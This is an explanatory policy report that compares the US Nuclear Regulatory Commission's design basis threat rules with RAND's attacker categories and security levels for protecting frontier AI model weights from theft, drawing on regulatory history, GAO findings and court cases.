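# The NRC design basis threat as a model for securing frontier AI model weights

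## What a design basis threat is, and why it is compared with AI security

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a guarded site must be able to defeat. *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011) defines it as a profile of an adversary's type, composition and capabilities. The term comes from nuclear regulation. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and materials, writes the description, and the companies it licenses (licensees) build their defences to match. NRC regulations have included design basis threats since 1979.

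Design basis threats exist to settle how much protection is enough. People can imagine endless attacks, so "secure" means little until someone specifies the attacker. NRC staff follow intelligence on what terrorists can do, and the NRC's *Threat Assessment* calls the result a reasonable hypothetical threat, which is more modest than a forecast.

Developers of the most advanced AI models face the same question about their models' weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the possible thieves range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defences. This framework serves some of the same purposes for AI that the design basis threat serves for nuclear plants.

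### An attacker, not a list of defences

The nuclear rule is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). Its core, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, is about a page long. In it, the NRC describes an armed assault force, an insider, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack, and directs licensees to design their protection against them. It does not specify guard numbers or wall thicknesses. Details such as specific weapons are in non-public guidance called the adversary characteristics documents.

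When the NRC rewrote the rule after 11 September 2001, it defended this separation of attacker from defence in its replies to public comments, published in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Some commenters wanted the rule to require visible barriers in the water beside plants on rivers and coasts. The NRC added a boat bomb to the threat and left the barriers to a different rule. Another commenter complained that the threat omitted long-burning fires, and the NRC replied that a fire is something an attack causes, not a characteristic of an attacker. A third argued that every plant needs its own threat because locations and neighbours differ. The NRC refused because comparable facilities face the same attacker, and each licensee's plans address the differences between sites.

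A licensee sets out its defence in a physical security plan, a contingency plan for responding to an attack and a training plan for its guards. Varnado also lists a cyber security plan. The NRC reviews and approves the plans, then tests power plants with force-on-force exercises, which are mock armed attacks.

Licensees have less freedom than they would under 10 CFR 73.1 alone. A companion rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.55, requires them to defeat the threat and also to meet many fixed requirements, including a minimum of ten armed responders. The NRC (2026) proposed in June to delete that number and many of the other fixed requirements, and to judge licensees on whether their defence works. For decades, then, the agency has combined a stated attacker with compulsory minimum measures, and an AI security standard that borrowed only the stated attacker would omit those measures.

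### Sabotage and theft

The rule covers two threats. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. A saboteur has to reach something vital and break it. Theft or diversion is the removal, by outsiders or insiders, of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. A thief has to get in and then get the material out, which gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack.

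Power reactors must defend against sabotage only. Category I facilities must defend against both. These are fuel plants that may hold what the regulations call a formula quantity of strategic material, and the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* gives the thresholds (SNM is special nuclear material, the legal name for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). Two kilograms of plutonium is enough, or two of uranium-233, or five of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. For mixtures the NRC uses a formula:

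grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Category I begins at 5,000. A site with 1 kilogram of plutonium and 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 meets that threshold exactly, though neither amount would reach it alone.

The NRC's *Fuel Fabrication* lists only two licensed Category I fuel plants: Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and a BWXT plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. According to the NRC, such plants make fuel for the US Navy's reactors and dilute highly enriched uranium for civilian use.

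The public text describes the two threats in almost identical words. The NRC explains that the differences lie in the guidance on how licensees should comply, and that these differences are classified. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the thief that Erwin must stop is stronger than the saboteur that an ordinary power plant must stop, or by how much.

### Who is covered

Whether the design basis threat covers a site depends on what an attacker could achieve there, which the NRC has judged separately for each type of facility and material.

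| Site | Sabotage threat applies | Theft threat applies |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Yes | No |
| Category I fuel facility | Yes | Yes |
| Category II or III fuel facility (smaller or less enriched holdings) | No | No |
| Research or test reactor | No | No |
| Spent fuel store under a reactor owner's general licence | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Spent fuel store with its own specific licence | No | No |

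The theft threat does not apply to power reactors because their used fuel is so hard to steal. It is large, hot and intensely radioactive, and the NRC regards most of it as "self-protecting". The agency applied similar reasoning to fresh fuel in 2005, when the Catawba plant wanted to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. Legally this was Category I material, but each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Plutonium made up less than six percent of the fuel, so a thief would have needed a lot of it and an elaborate extraction process to get enough for a weapon. The NRC therefore exempted the plant from several theft protections.

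Research reactors are the harder case because some held Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium in 2007. Two commenters asked why these reactors should not have to protect it as any other Category I site does. The NRC kept them exempt from both design basis threats and applied a lighter set of rules. It answered that most such reactors hold limited quantities, in forms that people cannot easily disperse or handle, and that the risk to the public from radiation exposure is relatively low. It also said that the remaining reactors were due to convert to low-enriched fuel or intended to. Much of this answer concerns sabotage, but the commenters had asked about theft, and the low risk of a radiation release does not matter to a thief. The planned conversions were the better reply, since they would remove the highly enriched uranium altogether.

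Such grading can be uneven. For example, two spent fuel stores with nearly identical fuel in identical casks can fall under different rules because they hold different kinds of licence. The NRC acknowledged the discrepancy in 2007 but said that orders issued in 2002 had given both kinds of store equivalent protection.

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would take the grading further. Spent fuel stores outside an operating reactor's protected area could be exempt from the design basis threat. A reactor owner could also try to show that the plant has no "achievable target set", which is a group of equipment that the design basis attacker could disable to irreversibly cause a release above set dose limits. An owner who could show this without counting on guards, alarms or operators would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. The proposal would keep the same attacker but require much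 less protection at plants where that attacker could not cause such a release.

Critics think the proposed changes would weaken plants' defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the purpose was simply to save owners money. The NRC does expect industry to save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, but that covers the whole package, including changes to drug testing and fatigue rules. The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a separate licensing rule as the first major reactor change that the NRC had completed under the same executive order.

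### What a thief gets from model weights

Training a frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its time, takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and accumulated engineering knowledge, and the weights are the result. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights skips the training and, by RAND's account, needs only two other things: computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. These figures are for 2024 models, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one.

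The main worry about stolen model weights is harm to the public, rather than the developer's commercial loss. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to someone with a private copy. If a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack, the public has a stake in how well the developer protects it. RAND warns that because developers write their own threat models, one security team's unusual view of the likely attacker could have effects far outside the company. The same reasoning supports having a nuclear regulator define the threat itself, since the people downwind of a reactor have no say in how many guards its owner hires.

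RAND's report is meant to give developers and governments a shared vocabulary for this. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, running from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. They then listed the ways an attacker could reach the weights and, with the experts' help, estimated how feasible each would be for each category. Finally, they defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the category of attacker it could likely thwart, and set a benchmark for each level by listing the measures they estimated to be the minimum. Unlike 10 CFR 73.1, the report has no legal force. It also describes a range of attackers, whereas the NRC fixes one for each kind of harm, so someone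 still has to choose which category to defend against.

### Copying is not taking

Of the two nuclear design basis threats, theft is the closer match for AI model weights. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes attacks that corrupt a model or knock it offline, which would be the counterpart of sabotage. The comparison is slightly awkward because most sites subject to a design basis threat are power reactors guarding against sabotage, while the theft threat applies to two fuel plants.

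Even there the comparison is imperfect. Stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, and the NRC requires licensees to account for their material partly so that they will notice such a loss. Copying weights leaves the original intact, and the developer may find traces in network logs or nothing at all. Police can in principle recover stolen plutonium, but a developer cannot confirm that it has recovered every copy of a file. Once weights are freely available online, guarding the original no longer keeps anyone from using them. Irreversible leaks had already happened when RAND wrote its report, which identifies one certain and one debatable example among the leading models of their day, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

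Weights also lack the properties that let the NRC relax its security requirements for spent fuel. They give off no heat or radiation, and using them doesn't require the kind of elaborate extraction process that counted in Catawba's favour. Their only physical defence is their size. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes and would keep growing, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block if someone is monitoring outgoing data. But customers expect to be able to use the model online at any hour, so a developer cannot simply store the weights offline.

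AI models are also harder to grade by risk than nuclear material. An inspector can check a threshold of five kilograms of uranium-235 with a scale. RAND would apply its security measures according to the danger a model poses, but it called assessing that danger a nascent field and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

### Four tasks

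Anyone setting a design basis threat for an AI developer would first have to describe the attacker in enough detail that two companies would prepare for the same thing. They would then have to decide how much of that threat the company is responsible for defending against. The NRC limits this to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. An AI threat would need its own limit, since RAND's highest category consists of operations by the most capable states. The company would then have to build a defence against the attacker described, and someone would have to test whether it works.

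The last task is revising the design basis threat. NRC staff report to the agency's commissioners every 12 months on whether its two threats are still valid, and are to alert them immediately if new information casts doubt on either. The staff look for changes in the attackers. Reviewers of a design basis threat for AI would also have to track changes in the asset, because a developer's next model may be worth far more to a thief than its last, whereas plutonium is no more useful to a bomb-maker now than it was in 1979.

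## Describing the attacker: the NRC's rule and RAND's five categories

The NRC's 1979 rule described the attacker as a small group of trained, armed people with help from one insider. In 1994 the agency added a four-wheel-drive vehicle, which the attackers could use for transport or as a bomb. The year before, terrorists had set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, and an intruder had driven a car through the gates of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

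After 11 September 2001, the NRC issued orders requiring licensees to defend against a stronger attacker before it rewrote the rule. An order binds the existing licensees it names, and the NRC can put one into force without first inviting public comment. In February 2002 the NRC ordered licensees to address weaknesses in their computer systems, and on 29 April 2003 it added new attacker characteristics to both design basis threats. Licensees had to revise their plans; add patrols, guard posts and barriers; check vehicles farther from their sites; and screen workers more thoroughly.

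Congress then told the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, to revise the rule and consider 12 factors, including large coordinated teams, several insiders at once, suicide attacks, attacks from water and air, large explosives, and cyber and biochemical threats. The agency did not have to adopt any of them. It received 919 comments on its proposal and issued a final rule in March 2007 that left out aircraft attack.

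The NRC said that existing licensees would not need to change their approved plans, because the earlier orders already covered everything in the new rule. So for about four years, the published rule had described a weaker attacker than the one plants were guarding against.

### The old wording and the new

| Element | Before 2007 | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, sabotage | "several persons" | A force that can attack as one group, several groups, groups plus individuals, or separate individuals |
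| Attackers, theft | "a small group", able to split into two or more teams | Same as for sabotage |
| Commitment and knowledge | Well-trained and dedicated | Also "willing to kill or be killed", and able to identify the right targets |
| Inside help | "a knowledgeable individual" | "knowledgeable inside assistance", with no number |
| Weapons | "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "including" hand-held automatic weapons |
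| Transport | Four-wheel-drive vehicle (sabotage) or land vehicles (theft) | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bombs | Four-wheel-drive bomb, sabotage only | Land and waterborne bombs, either of which may accompany an assault |
| Insider acting without outside attackers | An individual; for theft, also a conspiracy | "An internal threat" |
| Cyber | Nothing | "A cyber attack" |

Several of these edits removed an upper limit. "Up to and including" made the hand-held automatic weapon the most powerful that a licensee had to expect, whereas "including" makes it an example. Deleting "individual" removed the limit on the number of insiders. The edits gave the NRC the flexibility it said it wanted in defining the threat, but the public can no longer tell from the rule roughly how large a threat licensees must expect. That information is now only in the non-public guidance.

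The NRC's 2005 proposal described a group of attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Commenters objected that the word "or" might let a licensee prepare only for a single team, and they cited a 2005 licensing board decision in the Catawba case that had identified this ambiguity. Without fully conceding the point, the NRC changed the text to require a defence against "each of the following modes". A plan must now be able to stop both one large group and several small ones. An AI standard that described a thief who uses stolen passwords or software flaws would have the same ambiguity, since a developer could read it as permission to defend against only one of them.

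Until 2007, the theft threat included a conspiracy between people in any position who had detailed knowledge of the site, or items such as small tools, substitute material and false documents. The public text no longer describes this conspiracy, though the broad phrase "an internal threat" presumably still covers it. The deletion matters more for AI than it did for nuclear plants, because quiet theft by trusted staff is much closer than an armed assault to how employees might smuggle out model weights.

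The cyber element is just as brief, consisting only of the words "a cyber attack". The NRC explained these as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers in order to alter or destroy data and code, block access to systems, or stop equipment from working. These are all forms of sabotage, and the explanation leaves out copying data, even though the same words appear in the theft threat. The omission is understandable for a fuel plant, because thieves can't steal uranium by copying data, but copying is the threat that a developer of AI models needs to guard against.

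A companion rule on computer systems, 10 CFR 73.54, comes a little closer. The version the NRC proposed in June 2026 would require protection against attacks on the "integrity or confidentiality of data and/or software", but only for systems connected with safety, security and emergency preparedness. Confidentiality matters for these systems because a leak could help someone attack the plant. The data itself is not valuable in the way model weights are.

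### How the NRC sets the size of the force

The number of attackers is not public, but the NRC has described how it chose it. It analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and compared the results with earlier analyses to look for changes in the long-term trend. It kept the few very large attacks in the data. It also studied the far fewer attacks on protected facilities and terrorists' training manuals on armed assaults. Law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part.

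Even counting attackers requires judgement. Some commenters wanted plants to be able to defeat 19 people, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that the US government's annual terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four coordinated teams. The group size is 19 if the day counts as one attack, but four or five if it counts as four. Other commenters asked for a defence against up to two dozen attackers, and the NRC pointed to its new wording on multiple groups without giving a number.

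Statistics of this kind produce a range of group sizes, and the NRC still has to decide how large a group a licensee must prepare for. According to its public account, the agency bases this decision on its judgement of what private guards can reasonably be expected to handle. The account gives no percentile or other formula.

The NRC also says that the design basis threat is not meant to be the worst case, which would have no natural limit. Staff instead consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and other federal agencies review the result. This ties the threat to evidence, but it will probably miss tactics that nobody has yet used and that intelligence agencies have not detected anyone practising or discussing.

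The NRC argued in its 2005 proposal that publishing the force size, weapons, ammunition, vehicles and bomb sizes could substantially help someone plan an attack. An attacker who knew the figures would know what they had to exceed. The agency accepted that the public has a vital stake in the plants' security and cannot comment sensibly without knowing what types of attack they must withstand. It therefore published the types but withheld the quantities.

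Commenters called this a secret rulemaking, because the NRC could change the details without telling the public. The industry also complained that new guidance could impose costs on licensees without the usual analysis. The NRC answered that the adversary characteristics documents are guidance and not legally enforceable, and that the public rule contains every legal requirement. This is legally correct but somewhat misleading in practice, because the NRC has to approve each licensee's security plan and acknowledged that a change in the guidance could force changes to those plans. One large advantage of the arrangement is speed. The NRC can revise the details without a new rulemaking as long as they stay within the public rule's wording, which the 2007 edits made very broad.

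### The rewrite under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On security, the order directs the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". In February 2026 the NRC dropped three older rulemakings to strengthen security for spent fuel and a deep waste repository, citing the order as one reason, according to *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026). The large security proposal followed in June. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in announcing it that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

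Yet the proposal would not change the description of the attacker in 10 CFR 73.1. Most of its changes concern what licensees must do about that attacker, but two also affect how to read the description.

Licensees must currently protect against the design basis threat with "high assurance", which the NRC proposes to change to "reasonable assurance". It says that its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases are functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. If so, the edit would not change the standard, but "high" and "reasonable" mean different things in ordinary English, and anyone copying the nuclear model for AI would have to explain which they meant.

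The other proposal concerns safeguards information, the NRC's category for sensitive but unclassified security details, which includes its guidance on the sabotage threat. Licensees may currently store and process this information only on stand-alone computers. The proposal would let authorised people view it over a network, subject to standard federal cybersecurity controls. The NRC argues partly that the current restrictions do not fit the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". In 2007 the NRC had said that the rule did not focus on the attackers' identity, sponsorship or nationality.

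These statements are compatible if the NRC describes what an attacker can do and bases that level of capability on non-state groups. But the example is a warning for AI security. These documents, like model weights, can be stolen by copying, which is true of few other things in the nuclear system. The NRC would relax their protection partly because it does not define the attacker as a foreign intelligence service, while RAND's two highest categories consist largely of operations by such services.

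### RAND's five categories

RAND's researchers relied on expert judgement because there have not been hundreds of thefts of model weights to study. Drawing partly on 32 interviews, they identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. These include stolen passwords, previously unknown software flaws, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins. The researchers then scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each vector would be for each of the five categories of attacker.

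The categories themselves are defined by resources:

| Category | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One capable person | Several days | $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
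| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

These are rough equivalents, so an attacker does not need exactly 100 people to count as OC4. The categories describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wanted the weights.

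The budgets can leave out much of what an attacker has to work with. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would not leave much after salaries. Most of its strength must come from what the state already has, such as tools, trained staff and access to communication lines. A developer that planned its defence around the $10 million would badly underestimate this attacker.

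RAND's scores also rest on weaker evidence than the NRC's force size. The NRC could check its judgement against a long record of armed attacks, although few were on well-guarded sites. RAND's experts were estimating what secretive organisations could do to a new kind of target, and successful thefts by such organisations may never become public. But RAND published its categories and scores, so outside experts can say which ones look wrong, whereas only people with clearance can check the NRC's description of its attacker.

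### An OC4 thief under the NRC's headings

The following illustration describes an OC4 thief of model weights under the headings of the NRC's theft threat, to show how well the nuclear format fits. The wording is neither RAND's nor the NRC's.

| NRC heading | Illustrative OC4 thief |
|---|---|
| Modes of attack | Up to 100 people working for a year, able to attack over the internet, through staff, through suppliers and on site, separately or together |
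| Training and knowledge | Experienced professionals who know which machines hold the weights |
| Inside assistance | Employees or contractors who describe the systems, copy files or switch off logging |
| Weapons | Attack software, including exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker |
| Hand-carried equipment | Small devices for tapping a network or copying a disk |
| Vehicles | Rented servers and communication lines for moving terabytes of data out |
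| Internal threat | Staff with legitimate access who steal the weights themselves |
| Vehicle bombs | None |
| Cyber attack | Copying data, as well as altering it or blocking systems |

The NRC's treatment of inside assistance carries over almost unchanged, since its distinction between passive help (providing information) and active help (disabling alarms) works as well for a data centre as for a fuel plant. Other headings fit badly. A vehicle bomb doesn't help an attacker who wants an intact copy of the weights, and willingness to die hardly matters for a remote hacker. "Weapons", "vehicles" and "cyber attack" become parts of one long intrusion, which the NRC's rule covers in a single short entry.

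The NRC's format also has no heading for time or money, so the thief's year had to go under "modes of attack" and the $10 million was left out. An armed assault is a single event that the guards either stop or fail to stop, but covert attackers can fail, learn from the attempt and try again months later. Time is therefore one of the most important facts about a weight thief, and RAND was right to include it in every category.

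The illustration is still too vague to design defenses around. "Employees or contractors" could mean two people or ten, and two companies could reasonably prepare for different numbers. The NRC settles such questions in its non-public guidance, and a design basis threat for AI would need similar guidance. Developers would also need to consider what they disclose, because a company that announced its defenses were designed to stop OC3 attackers would be telling OC4 attackers that they could probably get in.

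### Whether RAND borrowed from the NRC

The NRC and RAND both define an attacker by capability and then ask for a defence to match, although RAND says its framework is not a compliance regime.

There is no documented evidence that RAND borrowed from the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 73.1. The resemblance seems to be structural, since people deciding how much protection is enough tend to describe an attacker, whether or not they know the rule. RAND names other models and comparisons: NIST, the US government's standards institute; MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques; and ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. ISA/IEC 62443 is the closest to RAND's categories because it also grades its security levels by the attacker's skills and resources.

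### How quickly the description ages

The NRC's public description has lasted since 2007 because it is general and because armed assault changes slowly. RAND's categories may not last as well, because they measure attackers by people, time and money, and AI is changing what a team of a given size and budget can do.

Cheap AI break-ins alone would not let just anyone steal a frontier model's weights. Even if an AI model could break into a well-defended company network without human help, at a few hundred dollars per attempt, a thief would still have to obtain that model without its safeguards, evade a security team and move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

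An attack using such a model would nevertheless be hard to place on RAND's scale. An attempt would fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, the amateur category, but breaking into a well-defended network is not what RAND meant by an amateur operation. Someone using these categories as a design basis threat today would have to state which AI models the attacker can use, and with what safeguards. Under the NRC's structure, the public rule could list AI assistance among the attacker's equipment, and the non-public guidance could specify how capable it is. The regulator could then update the guidance when a stronger model appeared, without rewriting the rule.

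## Deciding which attackers a private company must stop

The NRC sets the design basis threat (DBT) at the largest force against which it believes private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". A licensee therefore does not have to prepare for every attacker that intelligence analysts consider plausible. Licensees need no plan for defeating a stronger, "beyond-DBT" attack, but the NRC still expects their guards to fight it and to lose effectiveness gradually rather than give up.

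### Why private guards set the limit

The NRC's first reason is legal. Private guards can generally use only weapons that are available to civilians. In 2005 Congress let the NRC authorise more powerful ones, but the heaviest are still reserved for the military and the police. The NRC thinks it unreasonable to demand a defence that only those weapons could provide. The law also restricts tactics. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NRC's commissioners agreed in 2003 that guards need not literally "defeat" an attack, because this could require offensive tactics that are illegal for them. Guards have to keep the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

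The second reason is that the military, the police and other agencies share responsibility for defending the country's infrastructure. Several commenters on the 2007 rule asked the NRC to define the boundary between the licensee's duty and the government's. The agency answered that fixing one was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted everyone to respond to as many kinds of attack as they could. Overlap makes sense in an emergency, but it leaves the government's share largely untested. In the mock attacks that GAO reviewed, plants only simulated calling the police and other outside agencies.

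Other commenters concluded that if private guards cannot stop an attack, the government should provide the guards. The NRC replied that it had no authority to provide them and that doing so would be unwise, because a plant would then have two groups of staff under separate command, both responsible for reactor safety during an attack.

The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, sets its own, higher design basis threat. GAO found that the two agencies used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups, but that the department's sabotage threat included weapons the NRC's did not. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in *GAO Report* that the two Category I fuel plants could together store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, the same material held at the weapons sites. It said the plants prepared for about half as many attackers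 as the weapons sites did, with less lethal weapons.

POGO presented this as confirmed by GAO, but GAO's public comparison concerned sabotage, not theft from fuel plants. The NRC told GAO that comparing power plants with weapons sites was invalid, because stealing a weapon would do more harm and a thief has to get out as well as in. That explains why power plants could prepare for a weaker attacker, but not why a fuel plant holding the same material as a weapons site could. If POGO's figures were right, the attacker a site had to stop depended partly on who owned it.

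### Whether cost plays a part

A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate for public safety, but may consider it for measures beyond that level. The agency did so in 1994, when it treated protection against truck bombs as an additional precaution and weighed the costs against the benefits. In 2007 the NRC said it had not considered cost in defining the threat, though cost might affect the guidance on how licensees comply.

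GAO's account of the 2003 revision, on which the 2007 rule was based, makes this hard to accept in full. NRC threat analysts sent a draft to the industry and state and federal agencies in January 2003. They asked the industry what private guards could reasonably handle and what the defences would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, replied that defending against one proposed weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It put the cost of defending against a violent insider at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff.

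The analysts then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped several weapons it had objected to. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what was reasonable. GAO concluded that the process created an appearance of industry influence, because the same people were judging the threat and hearing the industry's objections. GAO did not find that the industry had dictated the result, and the analysts kept the violent insider and a weapon they described as a terrorist staple since the 1970s.

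The commissioners made further cuts, removing two weapons that their analysts had recommended, including one commonly used by terrorists. They gave no reason in the document recording the decision, but their individual comments show that they applied different tests. One thought the weapons were characteristic of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to keep both and told GAO that he supported one because defending against it was affordable. Cost therefore influenced at least one commissioner, though in favour of a stronger design basis threat.

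Some sites did not have enough land to put vehicle barriers at the distance a larger vehicle bomb would require. One commissioner suggested making the larger bomb the standard and exempting the sites that lacked the space, but the majority chose the smaller bomb for every site. A regulator of AI developers would face the same choice if a large company could afford defences that a small one could not. If the regulator required only what every company could manage, the standard would be limited to the threats that the least capable company could stop. Setting a higher standard with exemptions would at least show which companies fall short of it.

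GAO recommended that the NRC keep its threat analysts away from the industry and write down how the commissioners should decide what is unreasonable to expect of private guards. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. In response to the first, other NRC staff now make the initial evaluation of the industry's comments, and the analysts finish their own assessment before they can take any part. GAO was generous in counting the 2007 rule as implementing the second. The rule added new kinds of attack and clarified an older exemption, but it did not give the explanation GAO had asked for of how to weigh the factors. The NRC argued in the rule that detailed criteria would unduly restrict its judgement.

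### Enemies of the United States

Under the older exemption, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant for a reactor licence need not provide specific protection against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor adopted the rule amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. A court upheld it in 1968, accepting that designing reactors to withstand every modern weapon was impractical and that the whole nation shared the risk of enemy attack.

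Read literally, "other person" could cover any terrorist group hostile to the United States, which would leave few attackers for the design basis threat to cover. In 1994 the industry cited the exemption, 10 CFR 50.13, to argue against adding a truck bomb to the threat. The NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than stopping a missile. In 2007 the industry argued that any further increase in the threat would conflict with the exemption, and the NRC disagreed again.

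The NRC uses "enemy of the state" to describe who is attacking and "beyond-DBT" (beyond the design basis threat) to describe what the attacker can do. An attack too strong for private guards is beyond-DBT no matter who carries it out. As guards acquire better weapons and methods, the agency can raise the design basis threat without changing the enemy-of-the-state exemption.

The distinction is sensible, but the commissioners did not keep to it in 2003, when one of them used the enemy exemption to argue against particular weapons. They had also asked the agency's lawyers to explain what makes an attack characteristic of an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but GAO found no definition that the commissioners had agreed on.

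### The aircraft case

Aircraft were the hardest case for the NRC's limit, because the attacks that led to the new rule had used hijacked airliners. In 2004 an advocacy group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for "beamhenges", which are shields of steel beams and cables built some distance from a plant's important buildings to protect them from a crashing aircraft. About 820 of the 919 public comments supported beamhenges or similar barriers.

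The NRC excluded aircraft attacks from the design basis threat. It said that shooting down an aircraft requires military weapons, and that a private company would have little time to identify the aircraft as hostile, get permission to fire, and shoot it down without harming people nearby. The agency relied instead on the armed forces and on aviation security measures such as reinforced cockpit doors and air marshals.

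Plants still had to limit the damage. In February 2002 the NRC ordered them to plan for losing large areas to fire or explosion, and to find ways to cool the reactor core and spent fuel with equipment they had or could readily obtain. After inspectors found significant differences between plants' plans, the agency issued further guidance and, in 2006, more orders. It said its engineering studies of a limited number of plants had found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

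Much of the NRC's argument was about shooting down aircraft, and that part doesn't apply to steel shields, which require no missiles or permission to fire. The agency rejected shields separately because it considered its measures for limiting damage already sufficient. Whether they were sufficient depends on the engineering evidence, and the legal dispute was partly about whether the NRC had dealt with that evidence properly.

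Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the rule together with a local group and the State of New York. It argued that the design basis threat should not depend at all on what private guards can handle. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The judges had to decide only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether its policy was wise.

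The majority compared an airliner to a missile, because guards can fight people who arrive in a truck but have no one to fight once an airliner has crashed. Once the NRC had reasonably decided that guards could not engage aircraft, it did not have to consider passive barriers in this rule. The majority also accepted that the NRC could rely on other parts of government, because the NRC was actively coordinating with them and had ordered plants to limit the damage.

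Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the aircraft issue but accepted the private-guard test, so all three judges upheld the test. He objected that the NRC had ignored contrary evidence. Argonne National Laboratory had warned in a 1982 study that a crash could cause "serious damage if not total meltdown". Another study had found that even a light aircraft hitting a control building could lead to a meltdown. The NRC mentioned neither study in its decision, and it had not offered the court its own reassuring studies, even for private inspection.

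Thomas also asked why the NRC treated barriers as critical against truck bombs but would not consider them against aircraft. The majority replied that the truck barriers were an extra precaution in 1994 and were never necessary for adequate protection. This answers the legal point, but Thomas had the better practical argument. A barrier can stop a truck without guards having to fight, so whether guards can fight an attacker is a poor guide to whether a barrier would help.

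In 2009 the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess how well their plants would withstand the crash of a large airliner, though it still treated such a crash as beyond the design basis threat. An AI regulator could likewise require companies to prepare for attackers that they aren't required to defeat.

### The same question for model weights

The hackers of a leading state are the most worrying thieves of model weights, but 10 CFR 50.13 does not require reactor owners to defend against that kind of attacker. The exemption covers attacks and sabotage and does not mention theft, but an AI rule modelled on it would free developers from any responsibility for stopping foreign governments. That would be a mistake, because state hackers also use stolen passwords and known software flaws, which any competent company can guard against. Under the NRC's later approach, which defines attackers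 by their abilities regardless of nationality, the company would remain responsible for stopping these methods.

The argument from legal limits is also weaker for weights. Private guards can't own air defence missiles, but a developer can lawfully isolate its computers, encrypt the weights, restrict staff access and limit how much data leaves the building. These measures are more like the steel shield than the missile. The main things a private company lacks are secret intelligence, specialised technology and the legal power to investigate its own staff thoroughly.

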